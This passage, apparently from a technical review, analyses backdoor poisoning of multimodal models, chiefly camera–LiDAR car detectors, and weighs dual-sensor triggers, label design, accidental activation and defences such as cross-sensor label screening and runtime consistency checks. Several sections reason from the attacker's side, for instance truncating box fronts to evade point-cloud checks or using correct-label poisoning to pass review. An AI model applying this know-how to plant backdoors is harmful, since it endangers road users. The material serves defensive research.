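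Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, found an even stronger imbalance in InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They poisoned it to produce a picture of a cat when the input picture contained a patch, the instruction contained a keyword, or both. The keyword accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's effect, a result they call backdoor modality collapse.

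The model could learn the image trigger on its own. When it was the only trigger in the training data, it succeeded 61% to 78% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the keyword. It became almost useless only when the model could also learn the keyword. This looks like modality competition, in which the easier trigger satisfies the training objective before the model learns the harder one. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that text provides a stronger and more consistent training signal, but they did not test this.

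### Scoring each sensor's share

To measure the imbalance, Wang and colleagues test the model with no trigger, with each trigger alone and with both. Let $v(S)$ be the strength of the backdoor's effect when the triggers in the set $S$ are present. In their paper, $v$ is the output's similarity to the attacker's target picture minus its similarity to the correct one, as judged by the image-comparison model CLIP. For two modalities $A$ and $B$, the attribution score of $A$ is

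$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[v(\{A\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{A,B\})-v(\{B\})\big]$$

This averages what trigger $A$ adds when it is alone and what it adds when trigger $B$ is already there. The score of $B$ swaps the letters. It is an application of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, and the two scores always add up to $v(\{A,B\})-v(\varnothing)$, the total effect of the triggers. The interaction score is

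$$I=v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})+v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction is positive if the triggers' combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if it is smaller. Across 18 combinations of triggers and poisoning methods, the text attribution ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 and the image attribution from 0.004 to 0.14. The interaction was always negative, though often only slightly.

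The formulas work with other measures of success too, so for a fused detector $v$ could be the attack success rate. Take an invented detector whose boxes shrink in 2% of scenes without a trigger, 90% with the LiDAR trigger, 10% with the camera trigger and 92% with both. Then

$$\phi_L=\tfrac12(0.90-0.02)+\tfrac12(0.92-0.10)=0.85$$

$$\phi_C=\tfrac12(0.10-0.02)+\tfrac12(0.92-0.90)=0.05$$

$$I=0.92-0.90-0.10+0.02=-0.06$$

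The two attributions add up to 0.90, the total increase over the 2% baseline, and the LiDAR trigger accounts for 94% of that increase. An attacker who tested only the complete trigger would find a success rate of 92% and might wrongly conclude that both parts were working.

The interaction can be slightly negative even when the triggers don't interfere with each other, because success rates cannot exceed 100%. Once the first trigger succeeds 90% of the time, a second can add little. If the two triggers in this example acted independently, together they would succeed about 91% of the time, and the interaction would be −0.07.

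The attributions alone can also mislead. The second and third detectors below are invented as well, and they have identical attributions although their backdoors work in opposite ways:

| Backdoor | No trigger | LiDAR only | Camera only | Both | $\phi_L$ | $\phi_C$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly LiDAR | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Either trigger is enough | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.90 |
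| Both triggers are necessary | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The measurement without a trigger also matters here, because if a researcher assumed a baseline of zero, the formulas would divide the detector's ordinary sizing errors between the sensors.

### Why clean reliance is a poor guide

Neither *BadFusion* nor *MOBA* reports the four success rates for a single poisoned detector, and the studies of speech, questions and image editing did not involve LiDAR, so it appears that no one has measured which sensor dominates a backdoor in a camera–LiDAR model. The same arithmetic works for the delay and adversarial experiments, which cover all four combinations. The values below are mAP points lost for the delays and percentage points of attack success for the object on the roof.

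| Experiment | LiDAR share | Camera share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net, one-frame delay, cars | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| BEVFusion, one-frame delay, all classes | 26 | 17 | +13 |
| EPNet, adversarial object on the roof | 8 | 50 | +14 |

For BEVFusion, the positive interaction means that each sensor partly makes up for a delay in the other. The camera dominates in the EPNet result, unlike in the delay results. The difference in detectors could explain some of this contrast, but EPNet also takes its geometry from the LiDAR points, so one might have expected LiDAR to dominate there as well.

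MVX-Net is the clearest example of why a clean model's reliance on a sensor is a poor guide to which sensor a backdoor can use. By the delay test, the camera's share in finding cars is zero, yet BadFusion's attack on MVX-Net worked through the image alone. The two experiments used different weights, because Shahriar and colleagues downloaded theirs and Chaturvedi and colleagues trained their own on poisoned data. A developer who tests a clean model to predict what poisoning will do faces the same problem, because poisoned labels can train a network to use image features that the clean model does not use. Such a developer might inspect only the point clouds and miss the poisoned images.

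How much a detector relies on each sensor when no trigger is present affects how much evidence a trigger has to overcome. In a detector that depends mostly on LiDAR, a camera trigger has to outweigh a point cloud that clearly shows the car, so for disappearance attacks it should be harder to learn than a LiDAR trigger. In MVX-Net, the camera trigger made more cars disappear than the LiDAR trigger did, which doesn't support this argument. But the two attacks changed the labels in different ways, so the results don't refute it either.

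To measure which sensor a backdoored model relies on, researchers would need to train a detector such as BEVFusion on scenes with triggers in both the camera and LiDAR data. They would then test both it and a clean control model on the same scenes with no trigger, the camera trigger alone, the LiDAR trigger alone, and both triggers. They would also need to vary the size of each trigger and the poisoning rate. Otherwise, LiDAR could appear to dominate only because they had paired a large cluster of points with a small sticker.

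## Triggers placed in both sensors

For systems that use both sensors, Zhang and colleagues suggested a trigger that combines an object, such as their cargo bag, to change the point cloud with a sticker in specific colours to change the image. They left this for future work.

MVX-Net learned resizing backdoors from a trigger in either sensor alone, so an attacker does not need triggers in both to get past fusion. Adding a trigger in the other sensor could still make the backdoor succeed more often. It could also make the backdoor activate less often by accident, when an ordinary car happens to carry something like the trigger. These aims conflict, because a backdoor that responds to either trigger should succeed most often, while one that needs both should have the fewest accidental activations. If a system compares its sensors' outputs, triggers in both sensors might also produce the same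 error in both outputs.

### What the labels have to teach

An attacker chooses between these two backdoors through the labels of the training scenes:

| Trigger parts in the scene | Label if either part suffices | Label if both parts are required |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Correct | Correct |
| LiDAR part only | Attacker's | Correct |
| Camera part only | Attacker's | Correct |
| Both | Attacker's | Attacker's |

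The columns differ only in the two middle rows, where the scene contains just one part of the trigger. An attacker who puts both parts into every poisoned scene supplies no examples for those rows. The network could then learn to respond to the LiDAR part, the camera part, either part, or only both together, and all four rules would fit the training data equally well.

The simplified detector illustrates which rule training might produce. It gives an ordinary car a score of 7. Suppose training continues until the complete trigger lowers the score by 12, to −5. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its input, so if both trigger weights start at zero, each part's effect on the score is proportional to the square of its strength.

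- If the parts are equally strong, each lowers the score by 6. One part alone leaves a score of 1, and the detector reports the car with probability 0.73. This is roughly a both-required backdoor, although nothing in the labels asked for one.
- If the LiDAR part is three times as strong, it lowers the score by 10.8 and the camera part by 1.2. The LiDAR part alone then cuts the probability to 0.02, while the camera part alone leaves it at 0.997. The sticker is practically useless.

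Training on correctly labelled scenes that contain only one part of the trigger rules out the second outcome. Under that outcome, a scene with the roof object, no sticker and a correct label would have a loss of 3.8, so training would have to reduce the effect of the roof object, the LiDAR part of the trigger.

*Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) tested a backdoor meant to make a model answer "wallet" only when two keys were present. One key was the word "consider" at the start of the question, and the other was a small patch in the middle of the photograph. The researchers altered 1% of the training samples and divided these into three equal groups. One group had both keys and the false answer, while the other two had a single key and the correct answer. The researchers then repeated the training with both keys and the false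 answer in every altered sample.

| Patch | Single-key samples in training | ASR, both keys | ASR, word only | ASR, patch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain magenta | Yes | 78.5% | 22.7% | 0.05% |
| Plain magenta | No | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Optimised | Yes | 98.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Optimised | No | 99.99% | 98.2% | 0.02% |

Without single-key samples, activating the backdoor depended almost entirely on the word. With them, the word alone still activated the backdoor in more than a fifth of cases when the patch was plain.

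The frozen object detector in these models can lose or distort a plain patch, so Walmer and colleagues computed patterns that the detector consistently labels as a particular object. It labels the best of these patterns as purple flowers.

Single-key samples are not strictly necessary, though. In their speech recognition experiments, Han and colleagues trained models on samples that all contained both the audio and the video trigger, and then tested each trigger separately:

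| Poisoning rate | ASR, both triggers | ASR, video only | ASR, audio only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 91.2% | 73.5% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 93.2% | 65.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% | 93.9% | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 95.8% | 0.7% | 6.5% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the model had learned mostly a video backdoor. At the highest, neither trigger worked alone, so the model had in effect learned to require both. Han and colleagues attribute the video trigger's decline to one modality suppressing the other, but if that were the cause, the stronger modality's trigger should still have worked alone. The case described above, in which the two parts are equally strong, fits the last row better, although it doesn't explain why the poisoning rate should matter so much. An attacker who uses only joint samples may therefore get a backdoor that requires both triggers, but can't be sure of it.

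A model may also fail to learn both parts of a trigger when its training labels make either part sufficient. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of poisoning their image-editing model. One used only joint samples, and the other added equally large groups with the image trigger alone and the keyword alone, all with the attacker's target picture. For a white square paired with the made-up word "mignneko", at a 5% poisoning rate, the attribution scores with joint samples only were 0.953 for text and 0.005 for the image. With the extra groups, they were 0.974 and 0.006. The model therefore hardly learned the image trigger, even from samples where it was the only sign of the target.

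The same kind of mixture worked in speech recognition once there were enough poisoned samples. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, Han and colleagues found success rates of 95% to 96% for the audio trigger, the video trigger and both together. At 0.05%, the audio trigger still never worked alone.

### Success rates

In these studies, adding a second trigger part raised the success rate only when very few samples were poisoned, if at all. In one test, Han and colleagues altered about 27 of 443,000 training questions. Adding a blue square to the keyword raised the success rate from 83% to 88% on one question-answering model, from 43% to 47% on another, and by half a percentage point on a third. The attack failed completely on the other two models, with or without the square. With slightly more poisoned data, the keyword worked almost every time on the first model, and the square made no difference.

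In speech recognition, poisoning both modalities did worse than poisoning either one alone at rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. The gap was 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, where one point is about 11 test clips. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the modalities compete. The result contradicts the assumption that more triggers always help, but the loss would matter little to an attacker.

At a rate of 0.05%, the pair of triggers reached 91.2%, three points more than the video trigger alone. However, another table in the same paper lists 88.2% for what appears to be the same setting, and the two tables match at the other three rates. If 88.2% is correct, the pair did no better than the video trigger alone at 0.05%.

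In Wang and colleagues' scores, the image attribution plus half the interaction gives the effect of adding the image trigger when the keyword is already present. For a pair of eyeglasses and the word "anonymous", with 5% joint samples, this effect is 0.106 − 0.109 = −0.003. The eyeglasses alone had an effect of 0.216, so the model had partly learned that trigger, but it contributed nothing to the joint attack.

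All of these studies tested triggers in good condition, with neither part degraded. On the road, a second part might be more useful as a backup, because a camera may not capture a sticker in the dark and a distant sign returns few LiDAR points. If the LiDAR part worked in 80% of encounters and the sticker in 60%, and they failed independently, a backdoor that needed only one of them would succeed in 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 92% of encounters. To train such a backdoor, the attacker would have to change the labels of examples that contain either part, not only those that contain both.

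### Going off by accident

Ordinary cargo could well set off a backdoor whose trigger is an object on a car's roof. Zhang and colleagues trained PIXOR on the cargo bag, then replaced it with other objects. The detector missed the car in 76% of frames with a cardboard box 40 cm wide and in 76% with a suitcase. An attacker who cannot find the same bag again can therefore use a substitute, but many drivers carry boxes and luggage on the roof, and a developer whose test data contained enough of these cars might discover the backdoor.

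Walmer and colleagues argue that requiring a second key makes an ordinary input far less likely to set off a backdoor by accident, since the input would have to resemble both keys at once. They measured how often a single key set off their backdoors, but not how often ordinary inputs did.

Suppose that 1 car in 100 carries something like the roof object and, independently, 1 in 200 carries something like the sticker. A reliable LiDAR-only backdoor would then go off for 1 car in 100, and a perfect both-required backdoor for 1 in 20,000. If the LiDAR part alone still worked 22.7% of the time, as the word did with the magenta patch, the figure would be about 1 in 435. With the rates for the optimised patch, it would be about 1 in 5,900. Even a backdoor that responds to one part only 1% of the time would go off by accident more than three times as often as a perfect one.

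The two parts of the trigger may also be correlated. A family car on a holiday trip is probably more likely than most cars to carry both a roof bag and a "Baby on Board" sign. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a sticker in an unusual colour, but the sticker would then be easier to notice.

A second key does not seem to make a backdoor harder to detect from the model's weights. Walmer and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell backdoored models from clean ones using the weights of the last layer. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the classifiers scored 0.54 and 0.60 for dual-key backdoors and between 0.53 and 0.61 for single-key ones.

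### Late fusion and agreement between the sensors

A jointly trained detector produces one set of boxes, so it has no separate camera and LiDAR results that could disagree. Late fusion combines separate results from each sensor, so placing a trigger in the second sensor as well could matter much more there.

If the developer trains both detectors on scenes that contain the roof object, the sticker and a false label, each detector can learn only the part of the trigger it receives. The camera detector never gets the point cloud, so it cannot learn to respond only when the LiDAR part is also present. The rule that merges the detectors' boxes then determines how the parts combine.

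The earlier example had a LiDAR branch that misses 5% of ordinary cars and 95% of triggered ones, and a clean camera branch that misses 20% of both. If poisoning also makes the camera branch miss 95% of cars with the sticker, and errors are independent, the system misses these shares of cars:

| Trigger parts present | Keep a box from either branch | Keep a box only if both branches agree |
|---|---|---|
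| Neither | 1% | 24% |
| LiDAR part only | 19% | 96% |
| Camera part only | 5% | 95% |
| Both | 90% | nearly 100% |

Under the lenient rule, adding the sticker to the roof object raises the share of missed cars from 19% to 90%. An attacker needs both parts to make the system fail reliably, even though neither detector has learned anything about the other's trigger. Under the strict rule, the roof object is enough and the sticker adds very little. The increase under the lenient rule is the largest benefit of a combined trigger that any of these arguments suggests, but the numbers are invented and nobody seems to have tested it.

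Scenes with only one part of the trigger help train a fused detector to require both parts, but they would spoil the attack when each sensor has its own detector. If equal numbers of scenes contained the roof object alone, the sticker alone, and both, the LiDAR detector would see the roof object as often with a correct label as with a false one. Its best estimate for a car with the roof object would be a probability of 0.5 for each label. The same applies to the camera detector and the sticker.

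The benefit also disappears if the developer trains the camera detector on separate, clean data, because that detector never learns to respond to the sticker. A system that checks whether the two detectors agree would likewise flag that only one had found the car. To make the sensors agree, the attacker has to poison both detectors or deceive both sensors directly, for example by coordinated spoofing.

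### Evidence from driving sensors

The closest well-documented attack on street scenes involves a colour camera and a thermal camera. In *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked a model that assigns a class to every pixel. They placed triggers on the same car in both images, using a computed texture in the colour image and a black-and-white checkerboard in the thermal image, and relabelled the car's pixels as another class. The checkerboard has only 8 by 8 squares so that an attacker could in principle build it from simple heating devices or cooling materials.

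With 5% of the training data poisoned, the model misclassified an average of 87% of the triggered car's pixels when both images carried the optimised trigger, compared with 65% when they carried an ordinary cartoon picture. A model trained on clean data misclassified only 9% with the optimised trigger, so most of the effect came from the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 12 image pairs, the figures were 69% for the optimised trigger and 34% for the cartoon. The optimised trigger's advantage was smaller on a second dataset, where the cartoon did slightly better at a poisoning rate of 10%.

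These results show that a two-sensor trigger can work in street scenes, but not that it works better than a one-sensor trigger, because every design Jiao and colleagues report had a part in both the colour and thermal images. They varied the transparency of each part and found that the colour texture mattered most. Colour and thermal images also share a pixel grid, so their model did not have to match a dense image to scattered LiDAR points.

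A limited search found no published experiment designed to test a dual-modality trigger against camera–LiDAR detectors. The closest is a comparison in MOBA, where Chaturvedi and colleagues adapted their earlier BadFusion attack to the physical sign. They inserted a LiDAR trigger into the point cloud "alongside the corresponding camera images" and trained MVX-Net on the result. The adapted attack had a resizing ASR of 63.26% and a poisoned mAP of 12.15%, compared with 95.91% and 4.80% for MOBA's LiDAR-only trigger. If each ASR is again based on about 49 samples, the adapted attack succeeded 31 times and the LiDAR-only trigger 47 times.

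It is unclear from the description whether the images contained a trigger. If they did, adding the camera part seems to have made the attack much worse. If not, the comparison is between two LiDAR triggers and is not evidence about combined ones.

If the images did contain BadFusion's patch, the real sign may have matched it poorly. Chaturvedi and colleagues designed the patch to be a single colour and to sit in an area with many LiDAR points, whereas the sign had lettering and hung on the rear window. MVX-Net could have learned to rely partly on a camera trigger that was missing or distorted in the test.

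The LiDAR part may have differed too. If the adapted BadFusion lacked both MOBA's modelled intensities and its distance adjustment, and the separate losses of 14.28 and 16.32 points are additive, its expected success rate would be 65.3%, one sample away from the reported figure. The LiDAR differences alone could therefore explain the gap. Chaturvedi and colleagues report no test of the adapted attack with only its camera part or only its LiDAR part, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

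A more informative experiment would compare MVX-Net trained on joint scenes only, with either-part labels, and with both-required labels, using the same LiDAR trigger throughout. The results from text, speech and image editing don't predict the outcome well. A keyword is identical every time, while a sticker and a cluster of points change with distance and light, so success rates of 100% are less likely. The imbalance between the parts might also be smaller, since MVX-Net learned LiDAR-only and camera-only resizing triggers about equally well. But equal success in separate training doesn't reliably predict balance after joint training. In the speech experiments at a 0.1% poisoning rate, the audio and video triggers did equally well when trained separately, but after joint training the audio trigger alone almost never worked.

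The argument about labels does carry over, because it doesn't depend on the kind of sensor. If an attacker divided a 15% poisoning rate into three equal groups, as Walmer and colleagues did with their 1%, only 5% of the training scenes would carry false labels. At that rate, MOBA's LiDAR trigger succeeded 65% of the time on MVX-Net, compared with 96% at 15%. A backdoor that requires both triggers might therefore need far more poisoned data in a fused detector than in a question-answering model.

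## Checking training labels against both sensors

Every backdoor that Chaturvedi and colleagues planted in camera–LiDAR detectors relied on false labels for cars that were still visible in the image and the point cloud. Each poisoned sample therefore contains evidence that its label is false, which a developer can look for before training. The second sensor is more useful in this check than in a jointly trained detector, because the check follows a fixed rule that false labels cannot change.

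### Projecting a label into the image

For one labelled scene, the check could work like this:

1. Project the eight corners of each labelled 3D box into the image and draw the smallest rectangle around them.
2. Run an independent 2D detector on the image and pair each rectangle with the detection that overlaps it most.
3. Score the overlap as for 3D boxes, but with areas instead of volumes, and flag low scores.
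4. Flag confident detections that have no label, since an attacker may have deleted the box, and labels that have no detection.

*Monocular 3D Object Detection with Pseudo-LiDAR Point Cloud* (2019) uses the same overlap score to correct a detector's own boxes, on the grounds that an inaccurate 3D box usually projects to an inaccurate outline.

Suppose the camera has a focal length of 721 pixels, as in KITTI, and a car 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high is 20 m ahead, seen from behind. Treating its rear as a flat rectangle, the outline measures

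$$\frac{721\times 1.6}{20}\approx 58\quad\text{by}\quad\frac{721\times 1.5}{20}\approx 54\ \text{pixels}$$

If the attacker halves both dimensions in the label, the projected rectangle measures 29 by 27 pixels and lies inside the detection. Their overlap is 0.25, below a typical threshold of 0.5.

At 60 m the car spans only 19 by 18 pixels. The halved label still scores 0.25 against a perfect detection, but a small error by the 2D detector now matters much more. The table gives the overlap when the detection has the right size but is off by the same number of pixels horizontally and vertically:

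| Detector error | Correct label, 20 m | Halved label, 20 m | Correct label, 60 m | Halved label, 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 pixels | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 5 pixels | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

With a 5-pixel error, a threshold of 0.5 would flag correct labels at 60 m too. A threshold of 0.3 would still separate correct labels from the tampered ones, but would miss milder tampering. For example, a label with each side cut by 40% scores 0.36 against a perfect detection.

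Calibration errors have a similar effect. *Towards Consistent Object Detection via LiDAR-Camera Synergy* (2024) notes that the precision of projected boxes depends heavily on the calibration matrix. A sideways calibration error of a quarter of a degree shifts every projected box by about 3 pixels, whatever its distance, which lowers a correct label's overlap to 0.90 at 20 m and 0.72 at 60 m.

The image is a poor check on length. As in the late-fusion example, halving the length of a car seen from directly behind hardly changes its outline. The point cloud can provide a check. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, enlarge each labelled box, collect the LiDAR points inside the enlarged box, and calculate what share of them a candidate box contains. They do this to correct misplaced labels,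 but the same calculation would also reveal many false ones. In the late-fusion example, the points from the rear of the 4 m car would lie a metre outside the halved box.

An attacker could avoid this by leaving the rear of the box in place and cutting off the front. From directly behind, neither sensor records the front of the car, so neither contradicts the label. The developer would then have to notice that a car 2 m long is implausible.

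### How well such checks find real errors

When a label doesn't match a detector's output, either the label or the detector is wrong, often the detector. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes a check that compares camera and LiDAR detections on nuScenes. In a sample of 50 cases it flagged, 98% contained a real error, but these were detector errors, since the check did not use labels.

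The usual way to check labels is to rank the mismatches and have people review the top of the list. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, built a system called Fixy that looks for objects annotators missed. It links a LiDAR detector's boxes across frames, discards objects that already have labels, and ranks the rest by how typical their size and speed are. Kang and colleagues found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from the Lyft dataset, even though commercial vendors had labelled and vetted the data. In one 15-second scene that they audited exhaustively, the ten top-ranked candidates per class included 18 of the 24 objects that annotators had missed.

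*LMD* (2023) also starts from LiDAR detections. It uses a second model to predict how well each detection fits a real object, then looks for detections with a high predicted fit that don't match the nuScenes labels. Of the 100 highest-ranked cases, 43 were annotation errors. Ranking by the detector's own confidence found 6, and choosing mismatches at random found 3.

Measuring recall on a larger scale requires knowing where the errors are, so Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVDC*, planted errors in the 2D labels of KITTI and nuImages, a set of driving images. A detector flagged suspicious labels, and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, judged whether each one was wrong. The vision-language models had the most trouble with badly placed boxes. Of the badly placed boxes it received, Llama recognised 14% before fine-tuning and 90% afterwards, while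 GPT-4.1 recognised 59% without fine-tuning.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled KITTI's training images, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. They then tested several methods for finding errors in the original labels. Reviewing every mismatch found nearly all of these errors, but only 1.8% of the mismatches were real errors. Ranking by detector confidence worked best here, unlike in *LMD*.

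| Check | Errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, Lyft | Real, missing objects | 69% of top 10 | Not measured |
| Kang and colleagues, one internal scene | Real, missing objects | Not given for this scene | 75% |
| *LMD*, nuScenes | Real, all types | 43% of top 100 | Not measured |
| Vasa and colleagues, KITTI | Planted | 94% | 92% |
| Vasa and colleagues, nuImages | Planted | 78% | 77% |
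| Penquitt and colleagues, KITTI | Real, all types | 57% | 62% |

Planted label errors, including poisoned labels, seem easier to find than real ones. Many of the real errors also involve tiny objects. The original KITTI labels miss 41.5% of visible objects, counting those in regions that the dataset deliberately leaves unlabelled. But when Penquitt and colleagues considered only clearly identifiable objects at least 40 pixels tall, such as cars within about 27 m, the number of missing labels fell from 22,710 to 961, or 2.4% of the original label count. If an attacker deleted the boxes of one in ten nearby cars, the missing boxes should therefore stand out, but deletions at 60 m would be hidden among thousands of ordinary omissions.

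A second annotator could replace the detector, but this would take considerable work. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had several people recheck KITTI's pedestrians and found that at least 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate. Automatic methods overlooked up to 66% of these errors. Having 11 people answer one simple question about a box took 38 seconds of work in total, so asking one such question about each of KITTI's roughly 40,000 labels would take about 420 hours. Finding deleted boxes would take even longer, because someone would have to search every image.

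People also have trouble judging boxes around distant objects. The annotators for *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a roadside dataset, could not reliably determine a vehicle's size, position or orientation from a single scan when the vehicle had fewer than 40 points on it. The car at 63 m in Beuck and colleagues' example had 39 points.

### What screening would do to a backdoor

A limited search found no backdoor paper that tries this kind of label screening on poisoned detection data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes automated label checks in its procedure for preparing driving data, but for quality control rather than to detect backdoors. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), defenders who clean training data usually filter out anomalous-looking samples, often based on a network's learned features. Other defences for detectors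 act after training. *BadDet* (2022) proposes screening test images, and *ODPure* (2026) describes a defence that works without access to the training data.

As a rough estimate, if screening found poisoned samples at the same 62% recall as ordinary errors, it would cut a poisoning rate of 15% to about 6%. That is probably not enough, since MOBA's resizing trigger seemed to have some effect on MVX-Net even at 5% poisoning. To get the rate below 2%, screening would have to find about 88% of the poisoned samples.

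Precision would also fall at low poisoning rates. Vasa and colleagues reached 94% precision on a test set in which about 30% of the labels were wrong, which implies that their system flagged about 2.5% of the correct labels. If only 2% of labels were wrong, the same system would flag 1.84 wrong labels and 2.45 correct ones per 100 labels, a precision of 43%. A developer with plenty of data may find it acceptable to discard a few good scenes.

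Natural label noise makes the point-cloud check harder too. Justo Miro and colleagues found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 m in sequences from Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private dataset. A LiDAR takes about a tenth of a second to complete a scan, in which a car at motorway speed moves 3 m, and annotators had fitted boxes to points recorded at the wrong moment. A label of the right size that sits 2.5 m too far forward on a 4 m car overlaps the true box by only 0.23. A correctly centred label of half the length scores 0.5, so the innocent mistake looks worse than the attack. (The Argoverse 2 sequences were the ones with the fastest objects, so such large errors are probably rarer elsewhere.)

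Reviewers may not need to find every poisoned sample to detect an attack. If an attacker has altered hundreds of cars and a reviewer looks at a few dozen of them, the same coloured patch or cluster of points will keep appearing next to wrong labels, a pattern that ordinary labelling mistakes would not be expected to produce.

### Finding a reference the attacker has not influenced

The check fails if the reference detector has learned the backdoor. Vasa and colleagues warn that when a dataset repeats the same error in a consistent pattern, a detector trained on it may learn the error and reproduce the wrong labels. A backdoor trigger creates this kind of pattern. Training on one half of the dataset and checking the other would not help, because both halves contain the trigger.

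Penquitt and colleagues' new KITTI labels show how strongly a detector can learn to repeat the omissions in its training labels. Their YOLOv8-L, trained on the original labels, scored 74.7 mAP against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. A general-purpose detector like this is therefore a better reference for checking labels, even though it scores lower on the original benchmark. Kang and colleagues similarly credit their better results on internal data to a detector trained on labels that experts had already audited.

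If the attacker edited only one sensor's files, the developer may not need outside data to check the labels. When the trigger is only in the LiDAR data, a camera detector trained on the same poisoned labels should still work as a reference because, as in late fusion, the poisoned cars look like any others in the camera images. Similarly, a LiDAR detector could serve as the reference for a camera-only trigger. A developer who doesn't know which sensor's data contains the trigger could train both detectors and flag labels that disagree with either one's predictions. This would not work if a physical trigger appeared in both sensors' training data.

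### Poisoning with correct labels

Parsons and Li argue that attacks with false labels are unrealistic because developers review their data. The error rates above suggest that this review is less reliable than they assume. Their own attack, Mirage, leaves every label unchanged, so it does not need false labels to get past review.

They first trained a stand-in detector, 3DSSD, on nuScenes and then on KITTI's cars. They started with a random ball of 250 points with a radius of 1 m and adjusted the points' positions to make this detector report a car there with high confidence. They then added the ball to cars in 0.5% of the training frames and fine-tuned PointPillars on the modified data. At test time they placed the ball on pedestrians and cyclists, and counted an attack as successful if the detector stopped reporting the person and reported a car within 3 m.

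Mirage's 73% success rate on PointPillars is the average of 63% for pedestrians and 83% for cyclists. A ball of random points reached 42%. The SECOND tests used a larger ball, a poisoning rate of 10% and a looser limit of 5 m. Mirage averaged 47.5% in those tests, below the random ball's 56.5%, but it did better than the ball when only detections with a confidence of at least 0.5 counted (25.5% against 8%).

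Some of this effect may not come from the poisoning. Parsons and Li designed the ball to look like a car to one detector, so it might also fool another that never trained on it. They don't report testing an unpoisoned PointPillars on the same scenes. Raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 12% also increased the success rate only from 73% to 83%.

The attack, which Parsons and Li tried only on LiDAR detectors, leaves the images unchanged. In a poisoned frame, the label is "car", the image shows a car, and the projected box fits it, so the label check described above would not flag the frame.

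The raw camera and LiDAR data do not match, however. The ball rests on the ground and starts out 2 m tall, so on a car 1.5 m high about 16% of it would stick out above the roof. With four copies of each point, that is roughly 160 points where the image shows only background, though the exact number depends on how far the optimisation moved them. At 20 m, the half metre above the roof spans 18 pixels, much more than a typical calibration error. A developer could outline the car in the image and look for LiDAR points at the car's distance that fall outside the outline.

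A real object would also remove this mismatch, because the camera would record it too, so the label, image and point cloud would all agree. Parsons and Li propose chrome spheres on thin dark struts, which a data-collection vehicle would record as it drove past, but they have not built or tested such an object. They suggest that a developer could still search for small clusters of unusually strong reflections near cars, but point out that traffic signs produce similar reflections throughout KITTI.

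## Comparing the sensors while driving

A backdoor planted with correct labels can get past every check of the labels, but it still has to cause an error on the road, and there the other sensor may contradict it. If the trigger that Parsons and Li designed makes a LiDAR detector report a pedestrian as a car, the camera image still shows a pedestrian. A vehicle could look for such contradictions as it drives:

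1. Run one detector on the camera image and another on the LiDAR scan from the same moment.
2. Project the LiDAR boxes into the image and pair each one with the camera detection that overlaps it most.
3. Mark objects that only one detector reports, and pairs that differ in class or size.
4. Raise an alarm if the same object stays marked for several frames.
5. Respond, for instance by slowing down.

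A cross-modal consistency check compares the sensors while the vehicle is driving. It uses the same matching rule as late fusion, but its two extra detectors only monitor a fused detector, which still supplies the boxes the vehicle uses to drive.

### Where the two accounts come from

As in late fusion, a separate camera detector cannot respond to a trigger in the point cloud, even if the developer trained it on the same false labels. So if a LiDAR-only trigger hides a car from the LiDAR detector, the camera detector should still report the car, and the check can flag the disagreement.

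If the developer instead trained both extra detectors on trusted data, they both find the car while the fused detector misses it. A check that compares only the camera detector with the LiDAR detector would find no disagreement, so it also has to compare them with the fused detector's output.

Comparing the features inside the fused network takes less computation because it needs no extra detectors. In BEVFusion, for example, the image network receives only the image, so a LiDAR trigger cannot change the image features while the vehicle is driving. The weak point is the part of the network that compares the features. If it was trained on the poisoned dataset, it may have learned to treat an ordinary image of a car and a point cloud containing the trigger as matching.

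For a disappearance attack, one would expect the following:

| Trigger | Separate detectors, trusted training data | Separate detectors, poisoned training data | Features inside the fused network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | Alarm: both find the car, the fused detector does not | Alarm: only the camera detector finds the car | Uncertain: the comparison may accept the trigger as normal |
| Camera only | Alarm: both find the car, the fused detector does not | Alarm: only the LiDAR detector finds the car | Uncertain: the comparison may accept the trigger as normal |
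| Both sensors | Alarm: both find the car, the fused detector does not | No alarm: both detectors miss the car | Probably no alarm |

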